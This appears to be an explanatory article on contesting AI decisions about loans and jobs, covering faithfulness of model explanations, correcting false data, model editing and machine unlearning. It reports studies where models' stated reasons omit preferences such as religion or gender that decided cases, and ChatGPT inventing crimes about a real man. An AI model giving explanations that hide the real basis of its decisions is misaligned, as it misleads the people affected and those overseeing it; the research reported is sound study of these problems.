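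In 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped between versions of an application. In one pair with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Two Gemma models favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Comparing versions in this way found 85% of the preferences that researchers had planted in a model to test the method, but it can't find a factor that nobody suggests.

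A difference of 3.7 points is a net difference of about 92 approvals out of 2,500. The study can establish that the preference exists, but most applicants would have got the same answer either way. A refused applicant who wants to know whether religion affected her result needs the paired test run on her own application.

These preferences also vary between models and set-ups. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and found little or no bias linked to names. But the models' decisions often didn't match the reasons they gave, so a model's stated reasons can be unreliable even where it doesn't discriminate.

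The best evidence in favour of such explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including the since superseded GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, income, staff turnover and other subjects. Other language models predicted the answer to the second case, first without and then with the explanation for the first. The measure of success was

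(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ and A₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other, sometimes stronger, models that had given the same answer.

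However, between 6% and 9% of the explanations from all but the smallest models led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, when asked whether a car should swerve, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die, explaining that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

This is compatible with the findings on hiring. An explanation can describe a model's main criteria well enough to improve predictions while omitting a small preference that decides borderline cases. The omission makes no difference for most candidates, but the borderline candidates it affects have good reason to contest the result.

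Asking the model what would have changed its answer is less dependable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on small tables for which the researchers could compute the correct reply. For example, they collected each model's income predictions for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, then asked what change would reverse each prediction. The suggested changes nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. In the income task, when the researchers asked for the smallest change, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. A rejected job candidate might be told that she needs ten more years of experience when one would be enough, or be given a number too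 low to change the decision.

Larger models may be better at identifying what would have changed their decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would reverse. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Requiring a model to identify the key evidence first made its edits smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but less likely to reverse the classification. An employer that chose its instructions to a model by how sensible the explanations looked could therefore end up with less accurate explanations.

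Employers have to test the model on their own tasks, because suppliers' figures are not enough. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

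### Looking inside the model

*Feature attribution* estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a result. For a CV, the simplest version deletes one phrase at a time and records how the probability of an interview changes. This can miss repeated information. If a CV mentions Python three times, deleting one mention may change nothing, even though deleting all three would lead to a refusal. For images, attribution produces a map of influential regions. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, cite user studies in which people judged a model's decisions no better with such maps than with similar training examples.

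Other tools look for meaning in a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a list of activations x as a longer list z, as described in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026):

z = φ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and φ sets most entries of z to zero. A second set of weights turns z back into an approximation of x. The entries of z are called features. Because only a few are active at once, people can often name what a feature responds to, such as gaps in employment.

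An active feature has not necessarily affected the decision. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a strong association between a feature and a behaviour need not mean that changing the feature has a large effect. To check, an engineer subtracts the feature's contribution from the activations,

x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction that feature j adds to x, and lets the network finish its calculation. If the probability of an interview barely moves, that feature did not matter much for this CV.

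Bender and colleagues applied a similar check to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features. The dominant feature in these pictures represented trains in general and did not explain the choice between the two classes. They then ranked the features by how often changing one produced an image that flipped the classifier's answer. Changing a feature labelled "tracks" did so 40 times. The edited images showed that this label was slightly wrong, because the feature represented a central view down a receding track.

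Researchers can also use labelled examples to find a direction in a model's activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) says this approach often outperforms sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in four open models and moved the activations to a neutral midpoint, which reduced the gaps in interview rates to mostly below 1%. This also reduced the effect of listing an alumni group from a historically Black college, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. That is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, though no explanation had acknowledged this.

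Applying the same intervention to a single CV would show whether the answer depended on that direction, given everything else in the CV, but it could not rule out other causes. A large shift might also produce activations that no real CV would produce, which is the same problem as with z′.

### A refused CV

Suppose a woman applies to manage a software team. The employer's language model recommends against an interview because she lacks leadership experience, although her CV lists four years as the head of a team of twelve. The employer agrees to test alternatives. It runs each version 20 times, since identical inputs can produce different answers. The results are invented:

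| Version of the CV | Runs that recommend an interview |
|---|---|
| Original, in two columns | 2 of 20 |
| Original with another leadership post added | 3 of 20 |
| Same facts in one column | 15 of 20 |
| Original with a man's name | 2 of 20 |

The stated reason is a lack of leadership experience, but tests show that the decision depends on the layout and that adding more leadership experience hardly helps. The candidate should ask to see the text that the model received. If the conversion software scrambled the columns and separated her job title from her team, the explanation may have accurately described the garbled text, and the employer can correct the input. If the text is intact, the model itself is reacting to the layout. A new layout would then get her an interview, but it wouldn't help the next candidate who uses two columns.

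The tests don't establish whether she deserves an interview or why the layout matters. Two identical results of 2 in 20 also can't rule out a gender preference of three or four points, which Arcuschin and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of applications to detect. The employer could repeat the name test on the one-column version, where the model is less likely to refuse her, but would still need many more runs.

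She could have asked for a review without any of this. The letter claims that she lacks leadership experience, but her CV shows that she has it. Under Huang and Grote's triggering standard, that contradiction is enough for a review, whether or not the claim influenced the model. If the reason had been vaguer, such as "limited strategic fit", she would have had nothing to check.

A person's impression of an explanation is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024), 30 participants saw real or random explanations of job recommendations, and their opinion of the system barely differed between the two. Several wanted a direct link between the explanation and the CV or vacancy. An adviser can ask which lines of the CV each reason is based on. The adviser should also ask for the model's instructions, version and settings, because a rerun with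 different ones tests a different system.

Neither of them can examine the activations. If the employer rents the model from a developer, it probably can't either. It could find out that the layout changed the result, but would then need the developer's help to find out why.

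## If a person corrects a record or a false fact, does the correction reach the decision?

Even if the credit bureau agrees that the $3,000 debt belongs to someone else and deletes it from the applicant's file, her next application may still fail because of that debt. By then the bank has copied the entry into its own record, added it to her total debt and turned it into an embedding, and it may have trained a new model on the result. Deleting the bureau's entry doesn't change any of these. A false statement that a language model produces from its weights is even harder to correct, because there may be no entry to delete.

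### Following the wrong debt

| Where the debt persists | What has to happen | Who controls it | How she could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collector's books | Correct the name on the debt | Collector | A letter confirming that she does not owe it |
| Bureau's file | Delete the entry, recalculate the bureau score | Credit bureau | A new copy of her file |
| Bank's record | Delete the entry | Bank | An access request |
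| Derived features, such as total debt | Recalculate them | Bank | Her own sums |
| Stored embedding | Run the network on the corrected record | Bank or its supplier | Copies from before and after |
| Copies at other companies | Repeat the steps above | Each company | Ask the bank who received the data |
| Training set | Correct or delete her row | Whoever trains the model | Ask for a search by customer number |
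| Weights | Retrain on the corrected data | Whoever trains the model | She cannot check this alone |

The first steps are ordinary bookkeeping, but they have to begin with the debt collector. If the collector keeps the debt under the person's name, its next report to the credit bureau can restore the deleted entry.

A partial correction can mislead both the bank and the applicant. Suppose the bank's classifier uses a bureau score as well as the embedding, and the debt lowers the applicant's sum by 0.1 through the bureau score and by 0.4 through the embedding. If the bank updates the bureau score but reuses the stored embedding, her sum rises from 1.2 to 1.3 and her score from 0.77 to 0.79. Updating both would raise her score to 0.85. The bank refuses her again, and both may conclude that the debt made little difference.

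Ant International's precomputed embeddings could go out of date this way. They also draw on linked accounts, so a correction to one person's record should lead the company to recompute other people's embeddings too.

The applicant can't interpret the numbers in her embedding, but she can check whether they have changed. If all 1,024 are the same after the correction, the bank has not recomputed them from the new record. If they differ, the correction may not have caused the change, because a new version of the network would also change them. She should therefore ask which version the bank used and request a score from a new run.

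A bank can probably find a customer's row in its training set by customer number, but developers of language models may be unable to find a person's data at all. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from someone who had asked OpenAI for all their personal data that it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It said it could search for an identifier such as an email address, and had not found the complainant's, but that such a search would miss other mentions of the person. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs, but that does not change the weights of existing models. The complaint was about access rather than correction, but a company also can't correct a statement in its training data if it can't find it.

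Retraining is the surest way to remove an error from the weights, and machine unlearning tries to achieve the same result with less computation. For this applicant, retraining is the least urgent step. Her record was one row among millions and probably changed the weights very little, so running the existing network on her corrected record should give her nearly the right score.

### The Holmen complaint

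Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025. According to the complaint, he had written to OpenAI and received only a template reply. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to *fine-tune* its model (train it further on selected examples) until its answers about him were accurate.

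The right to rectification is easiest to apply when a company holds a wrong entry. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, write that an invented statement does not reproduce incorrect training data, because the model generates new content. If so, nobody can trace the murders ChatGPT invented about Holmen back to a source and delete them. In their view, whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT's answer gave a full name, a real town and a prison term, so Holmen has a strong case that it appeared factual.

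The complaint has since moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in October 2026. An earlier complaint about the accuracy of ChatGPT's output, which noyb filed in Austria in April 2024, also went to Ireland. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025, with no entry since January of that year. The Irish authority has few precedents. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts that Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over its legal basis for training and its lack of transparency, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. At that time, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

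OpenAI has since added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb accepts in its complaint that this may make the false story less likely to recur. Holmen could test this by asking again, but language models can answer the same question differently each time. Even if 100 answers in a row left out the false story, it could still appear in up to about 3% of answers, at the usual 95% confidence level. He would also learn little about how ChatGPT answers questions he had not thought to ask.

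### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

*Model editing* means changing a trained model's weights to alter a specific fact or behaviour without retraining. One of the best-known methods is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wrote facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle", and first looked for the place where a model recalls the object.

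"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes an experiment to find which activations help a model recall a fact. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 statements. They recorded the activations in the first run. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. If the correct answer became more likely again, that activation helped the model recall the fact. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Much of the effect passed through the feed-forward modules, parts of the network that process each word separately.

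ROME treats a table of weights W in one of these modules as a memory. A list of numbers k, the *key*, represents the subject, and the product Wk, the *value*, represents what the model recalls about it. An edit has three steps:

1. Compute the key k by averaging the module's activations for the subject's name over texts with different beginnings.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible.
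3. Replace W with a new table Ŵ that returns v for the key k:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits changes in directions that are common in other subjects' keys. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so a single calculation stores the new fact.

A small example shows how an edit can affect other subjects. Let W be the single row (2, 1), let k be (1, 1), and ignore C. The memory returns 2 + 1 = 3, and the engineer wants 5. Then Λ = (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the new row is (3, 2), which returns 5. A subject with the key (1, −1) gets 1 both before and after the edit, because the dot product of its key and k is zero. But a subject with the key (1, 0) used to get 2 and now gets 3, although nobody meant to change it.

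MEMIT, by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. It collects the new keys in a table K and the desired values in a table V, and adds

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V − WK

R is the error that the old weights make on the new facts. C₀ represents the old keys, multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly to protect them. ROME forces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts small errors on the new facts to limit damage to the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). The first of these layers makes a sixth of the required change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes the rest.

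After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of questions about the edited facts and to 89.7% of rephrased ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 edits made one after another with ROME, it gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the questions.

Neither method fits Holmen's case perfectly. Both replace one object with another, so OpenAI would have to supply a true statement, such as that he is a private citizen, and hope that the murder story disappears with the old answer. The methods suit a credit model even less. If the network has learned to treat payments to a certain pharmacy as a sign of default, there is no named subject from which to compute a key, and an engineer would first have to work out the right value.

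### Do the edits hold in real use?

Early studies of model editing used lenient tests and reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried six editing methods on questions that a version of Llama 2 had answered wrongly. After a single edit, the model gave the right answer to the corrected question in 38.5% of cases on average.

The researchers traced most of the gap to two testing practices. One is *teacher forcing*, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word. If the target is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with the wrong first name, the tester supplies "Horacio" before asking for the next word. The other is to cut the answer off at the length of the target, which hides anything the model adds afterwards. A model could pass such a test by calling Holmen "a private citizen", even if it then described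 the invented murders. When the researchers let Llama 3 finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some edited models repeated the answer many times or went on to contradict it.

Results were worse when the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, as a company would if complaints kept arriving. MEMIT's success rate was at most 0.2% on any of the three models. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%, and the others averaged about 3%.

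Later work has improved on this considerably. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that fine-tuning had performed badly because people applied it badly. They found that earlier studies trained a model on each fact until it had learned it before moving on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole list repeatedly, as in ordinary training, raised the success rate for 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% in one test on Llama 3. Their full method sustained 100,000 edits without loss of general ability, and worked on models with 72 billion parameters. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), two newer methods remained usable after 500,000 edits, while MEMIT's performance often fell to near zero in long sequences of edits.

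noyb's request that OpenAI fine-tune its model is therefore more realistic than the *Mirage* results suggest. But the developer would have to keep a list of everyone's corrections and train on all of it again when a new one arrives. For Holmen, that means a permanent entry that connects his name with a corrected answer.

Such a list would also be useful because further training can erase an edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks. In one case, fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 2 cut the success rate of 1,000 edits from 93% to 24%. Other edits survived almost intact, such as those they made to GPT-J with MEMIT before fine-tuning all its weights. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits are fragile because they sit in a few layers, whereas a model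 learns ordinary facts from many phrasings and spreads them more widely. Companies often fine-tune a supplier's model for their own purposes. This could erase a correction the supplier made, and the person concerned would have no reason to suspect it.

A corrected fact should also change the answers that follow from it. If Holmen was never convicted, he is not in prison, and he is not the answer to a question about child murders in Trondheim. ROME computes its key from the subject's name, so a question that doesn't contain his name may not trigger the edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance declines as more steps of reasoning separate the question from the edit. In the first study, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the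 methods it was compared with.

Editing is also harder in models that reason before answering. *CRANE* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that their reasoning may include arguments about conflicts between an edit and the model's other knowledge. Editing methods that changed the weights deeply enough to affect related answers also tended to destroy the model's reasoning format.

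Edits can also affect how a model treats evidence about other people. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a model with 7 billion parameters and then asked it about facts that the edits had not touched. For each question, the model received one correct document, one outdated one and one deliberately misleading one. After a cautious form of fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, although its score on a general knowledge exam did not change. After edits with MEMIT, its accuracy fell to 45%. Real searches seldom return such an even mixture of good and bad documents, so the everyday effect may be smaller. A lender that asks a language model to weigh an applicant's letter against her file should nevertheless repeat its tests after every round of edits.

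Anand also found that in three of five combinations of model and editing method, editing with published settings reduced the model to guessing in the exam. The edit success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so someone who checked only whether her own correction had worked would not have noticed the damage.

### Removing an attribute from every embedding

Some complaints concern what a model infers rather than a single fact. An applicant may suspect that her embedding reveals her gender and that the bank's classifier uses it. Nobody can delete gender from one coordinate, because it may be spread over all 1,024. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", removes it with a formula, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives in a form equivalent to

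r(z) = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

Here z is a person's embedding and μ is the average embedding. Σ describes how the embedding coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), or a near equivalent if Σ has no inverse, rescales the embeddings so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread. P then picks out the one direction where the averages for women and men differ, and Σ^(1/2) restores the original scale. The formula subtracts the result from each person's embedding. Among all methods of this form that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the embeddings least.

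Suppose each rescaled embedding has only two numbers, and the average is (0.5, 0) for women and (−0.5, 0) for men. LEACE sets the first number to 0 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged. The averages are now equal, so no linear formula can predict gender from the embedding with a lower expected error than giving everyone the same prediction. This guarantee is exact for the data engineers used to calculate Σ and P, and approximate for new applicants.

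It doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. If the second number is close to 0 for men and far from 0 in either direction for women, its average is the same for both, but a neural network could learn to tell them apart by its size. The bank's linear classifier could not use the number to give women a lower average sum, but women's sums would vary more, so the share of women above the threshold could still differ from the share of men.

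*Erasing the Wrong Thing* identifies another gap. LEACE's guarantee holds for the population as a whole, but not within groups defined by the outcome. For example, women might average 1 and men −1 on some feature among people who repay, and the reverse among people who default. If the four groups are equally large, women and men both average 0 overall, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But a linear formula can still tell women and men apart among people who repay.

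Karvonen and Marks made a similar edit when they moved the activations of CV-screening models to a neutral midpoint. If u is a direction of length 1 that separates the activations for male and female candidates, and m is the midpoint along it, the activations x become

x′ = x + (m − u·x)u

Everyone then has the same value along that direction, which is why the gaps in interview rates shrank. The edit happens while the model runs, so an employer doesn't have to retrain the model, but does need access to its activations.

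The candidate for the software job would have gained little from such a correction, because the layout of her CV would still have affected the model's output.

Erasing an attribute can't correct a false inference about one person, either. Suppose the bank's network infers from pharmacy payments that a customer is seriously ill, when she is collecting medicine for her mother. With enough health data about other customers, the bank could try to erase illness from every embedding. This would largely remove the correct inferences about illness as well as the mistaken one, which a bank might accept because it shouldn't be using illness anyway. Debts are different, because the bank has good reason to consider them. If it erased "has a debt in collection" from every embedding, the stranger's debt would stop counting against the loan applicant, but other customers' real debts would stop counting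 against them too. The applicant needs the bank to delete the stranger's debt from her record and run the network again.

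## Can a person's data be removed from a trained model, and would that change the decision?

If a row of the bank's training data contained the stranger's debt, correcting the applicant's record does not undo that row's effect on the model's weights. *Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its training data had never included certain records. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often read the right to erasure as covering trained models, although this is open to debate. Unlearning helps the applicant only if it changes the bank's decision, and it rarely would.

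### What counts as removal

The surest method is to delete the row and train a new model from scratch. Engineers judge quicker methods by how closely they match the result, but they can't simply compare weights, because two training runs on the same data produce different ones. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probabilities. *Exact unlearning* requires, for every set of models T,

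P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) = P(A(D∖x) ∈ T)

D is the training data, x is the row to delete, A is the training procedure and M is the unlearning method. The left side is the probability of getting a model in T by training with the row and then unlearning it. The right side is the probability of getting such a model by training without the row.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that

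P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Suppose training without the row would produce a model that approves a certain applicant 10% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, unlearning may produce such a model at most 11.1% of the time.

Guo and colleagues explain why unlearning must do more than bring the weights close to those of a retrained model. Suppose only one customer ever paid a certain shop, and the classifier has a separate weight for payments to that shop. Training without her record would leave that weight at zero. If unlearning reduces it to 0.001, anyone who sees the weights can tell that her record was in the training data.

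### Retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), meets the exact standard without full retraining. Engineers divide the training data at random into, say, 20 *shards* and train a separate model on each, with no information exchanged between models. The models then vote on each decision. If a person asks for deletion, the engineers retrain only the model whose shard holds her data, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all.

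The saving shrinks quickly if the bank collects requests and handles them together. When K deletions fall at random on S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K]

If the bank handles 50 deletions together, it would have to retrain an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95^50), or about 18.5, of the 20 shards, which saves less than 8% of the work of a full retraining. Handling the requests one at a time would take as much work as two and a half full retrainings, compared with 50 without shards. SISA therefore helps most when the bank has to act on each request immediately.

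| Deletions handled together | Data to retrain on with 20 shards | Data to retrain on with 1,000 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 18% |

Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that deletion requests amount to roughly one per million records. For a training set of 203 million rows, like the one behind Nubank's credit model, that is about 200 requests. Splitting the data into 20 shards would then save almost no retraining. With 1,000 shards, each would still hold about 200,000 rows, but the bank would have to run 1,000 models for every decision.

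The engineers can also divide each shard into *slices*, add them to the training data one at a time, and save a copy of the weights before each addition. After a deletion, they restart from the last copy saved before they added the slice containing the deleted row. This saves at most a third of the shard's training time on average.

Smaller shards also make models less accurate. In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed 8 deletions from 250,000 shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it processed 39 deletions only 1.4 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points. In another test, Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network already trained on public images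 and split only the later training into ten shards, and that share fell by less than 1 point.

A bank could likewise freeze its network and divide only the classifier's training data into shards. But if it had pretrained the network on customers' transactions, as Revolut did, their data would still influence the network's weights.

An organisation can save more work by grouping the data of people who are likely to request deletion into small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this might make the model less fair, because people from groups it treats badly may be especially likely to want their data erased.

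### Certified removal

A linear classifier like the bank's permits a faster method. Guo and colleagues estimate where the weights would have ended up without the deleted row. Training finds the weights w* that minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

The first term adds up the errors on the n training rows, and the second keeps the weights small, with a strength set by λ. At w*, the pulls of all the rows on the weights cancel out. Deleting a row upsets this balance, and a single step of Newton's method approximately restores it:

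w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the deleted row's share of the gradient (the slope of L at w*), and H is the curvature of L for the remaining rows.

For example, suppose the model is a single number chosen to minimise the sum of its squared distances from 1, 2 and 6, and ignore λ. Training gives their average, 3. The row with the 6 contributes a gradient of 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, and the other two rows have a combined curvature of 2 + 2 = 4. The step gives 3 − 6/4 = 1.5, which is exactly the average of 1 and 2.

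For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the step leaves a small error, which could reveal something about the deleted row. Guo and colleagues mask it by adding a random term to L before training. The errors accumulate, so the bank has to retrain once they exceed a fixed limit. Deleting unusual rows adds the most error, so malicious users could plant such rows and then request their deletion to force the bank to retrain more often. *Hard to Forget* (2021) studies poisoning attacks on certified removal.

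In one test, a photo classifier could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining. Each deletion took half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining, but preparing the classifier for deletions reduced its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The guarantee was also fairly loose, because the test used ε = 1, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of 2.7.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to deep networks. The proof needs a loss with a single minimum, so that engineers know where retraining would lead. A deep network's loss has many minima, and deleting a row could lead training to a different one. H also becomes unmanageably large, with about 10^17 entries for a network with 330 million weights, compared with about a million for a classifier with 1,024.

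Guo and colleagues get around this by freezing the network and removing data only from the linear classifier on top. That is enough if the network learned only from public data. If it learned from private data, they train it with *differential privacy*, which uses random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. The noise reduces accuracy. With a strict guarantee, a network trained entirely this way correctly classified only 22.7% of digits in photos of house numbers, compared with 71.2% when only the frozen part was trained with differential privacy and the classifier used certified removal.

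### Unlearning in language models

Developers of large language models seldom use either method. According to Bogen and colleagues, sharding is too expensive at this scale, and developers can't apply it to a model that they have already trained in the ordinary way. Instead, they adjust the finished model with a *forget set*, which contains examples of what it should lose, and a *retain set* of what it should keep. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the typical objective as minimising

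λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ

L_f is low when the model has lost the forget set, L_r is low when it still performs well on the retain set, and Ω penalises large changes to the model. The other symbols set the balance between the three. Methods differ mainly in their choice of L_f, and Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give formulas for several:

- *Gradient ascent* is ordinary training in reverse. Each step makes the text in the forget set less likely. Nothing in L_f limits how far this goes, so it can damage the rest of the model.
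- *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. If a text is now r times as likely as it was originally, NPO pushes 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and 0.2 once the text is a ninth as likely as before.
- *Representation misdirection* (RMU) shifts the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction, which disrupts what the later layers can do with them.

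The standard versions of these methods treat all the words in a text alike, although only a few convey the fact. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, mask the nouns in a question and measure how much this changes the probability of each word in the answer. They combine this change with the model's uncertainty about the word to give it a score, then concentrate the unlearning on the highest-scoring words. This improved forgetting and general performance in tests on three models.

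To test such methods, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all 200, tried to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compared it with a model that had never been trained on those authors. One of their measures, the *truth ratio*, divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct one, after adjusting for length. If these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.20, the ratio is 0.1, and the model still rates the correct answer as much more likely. None of the four methods they tested was effective.

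Because the authors are fictitious, researchers know exactly where the model learned about them, which is rarely possible with real people. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes MUSE, a benchmark that uses real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news. MUSE has about 11 million tokens (words or parts of words), according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). It better tests whether a method works on long documents, but neither benchmark concerns decisions about people.

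### Forgotten material can return

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information. Xiao and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 originally answered 57.6% of them correctly, and the unlearning method RMU reduced this to 28.7%. The researchers then retrained the model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%, which they had chosen to overlap as little as possible with the retraining material. Accuracy rose to 54.6%. The retraining material contained few clues to these answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

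Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions in which unlearning moves the activations. Most of the movement is along a few directions in which the activations vary a lot, and further training quickly reverses it. They estimate the share recovered along a direction as

1 − exp(−cσ²t)

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the first has recovered 95% by the time the second has recovered about 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore made unlearning work mainly on the low-variance directions. Their best combination of methods reduced accuracy to 25.9%, and further training raised it only to 31.6%. General knowledge scores stayed almost unchanged, at 64.7% instead of 65.1%. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that a different form of training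 would fail too.

Unlearned information can also return by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model unlearn ten of TOFU's authors and then trained it on harmless questions. Training on questions about other authors brought back the forgotten names if the wording resembled that of the original questions ("What is the full name of the author born in…"). Questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or occupations were less effective, even though they named the authors. The researchers propose paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which made recovery much harder.

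A lender that adapts a supplier's language model to its own application forms could undo the deletion of a person's data, or erase an edit to the model, even if it trains on nothing about that person.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" has come to mean two things. *Removal* eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, and *suppression* makes certain outputs less likely. Most methods for language models only suppress, as does an output filter that blocks a name. Suppression may be enough for someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating her address, but not if the law requires the company to remove her data from the model.

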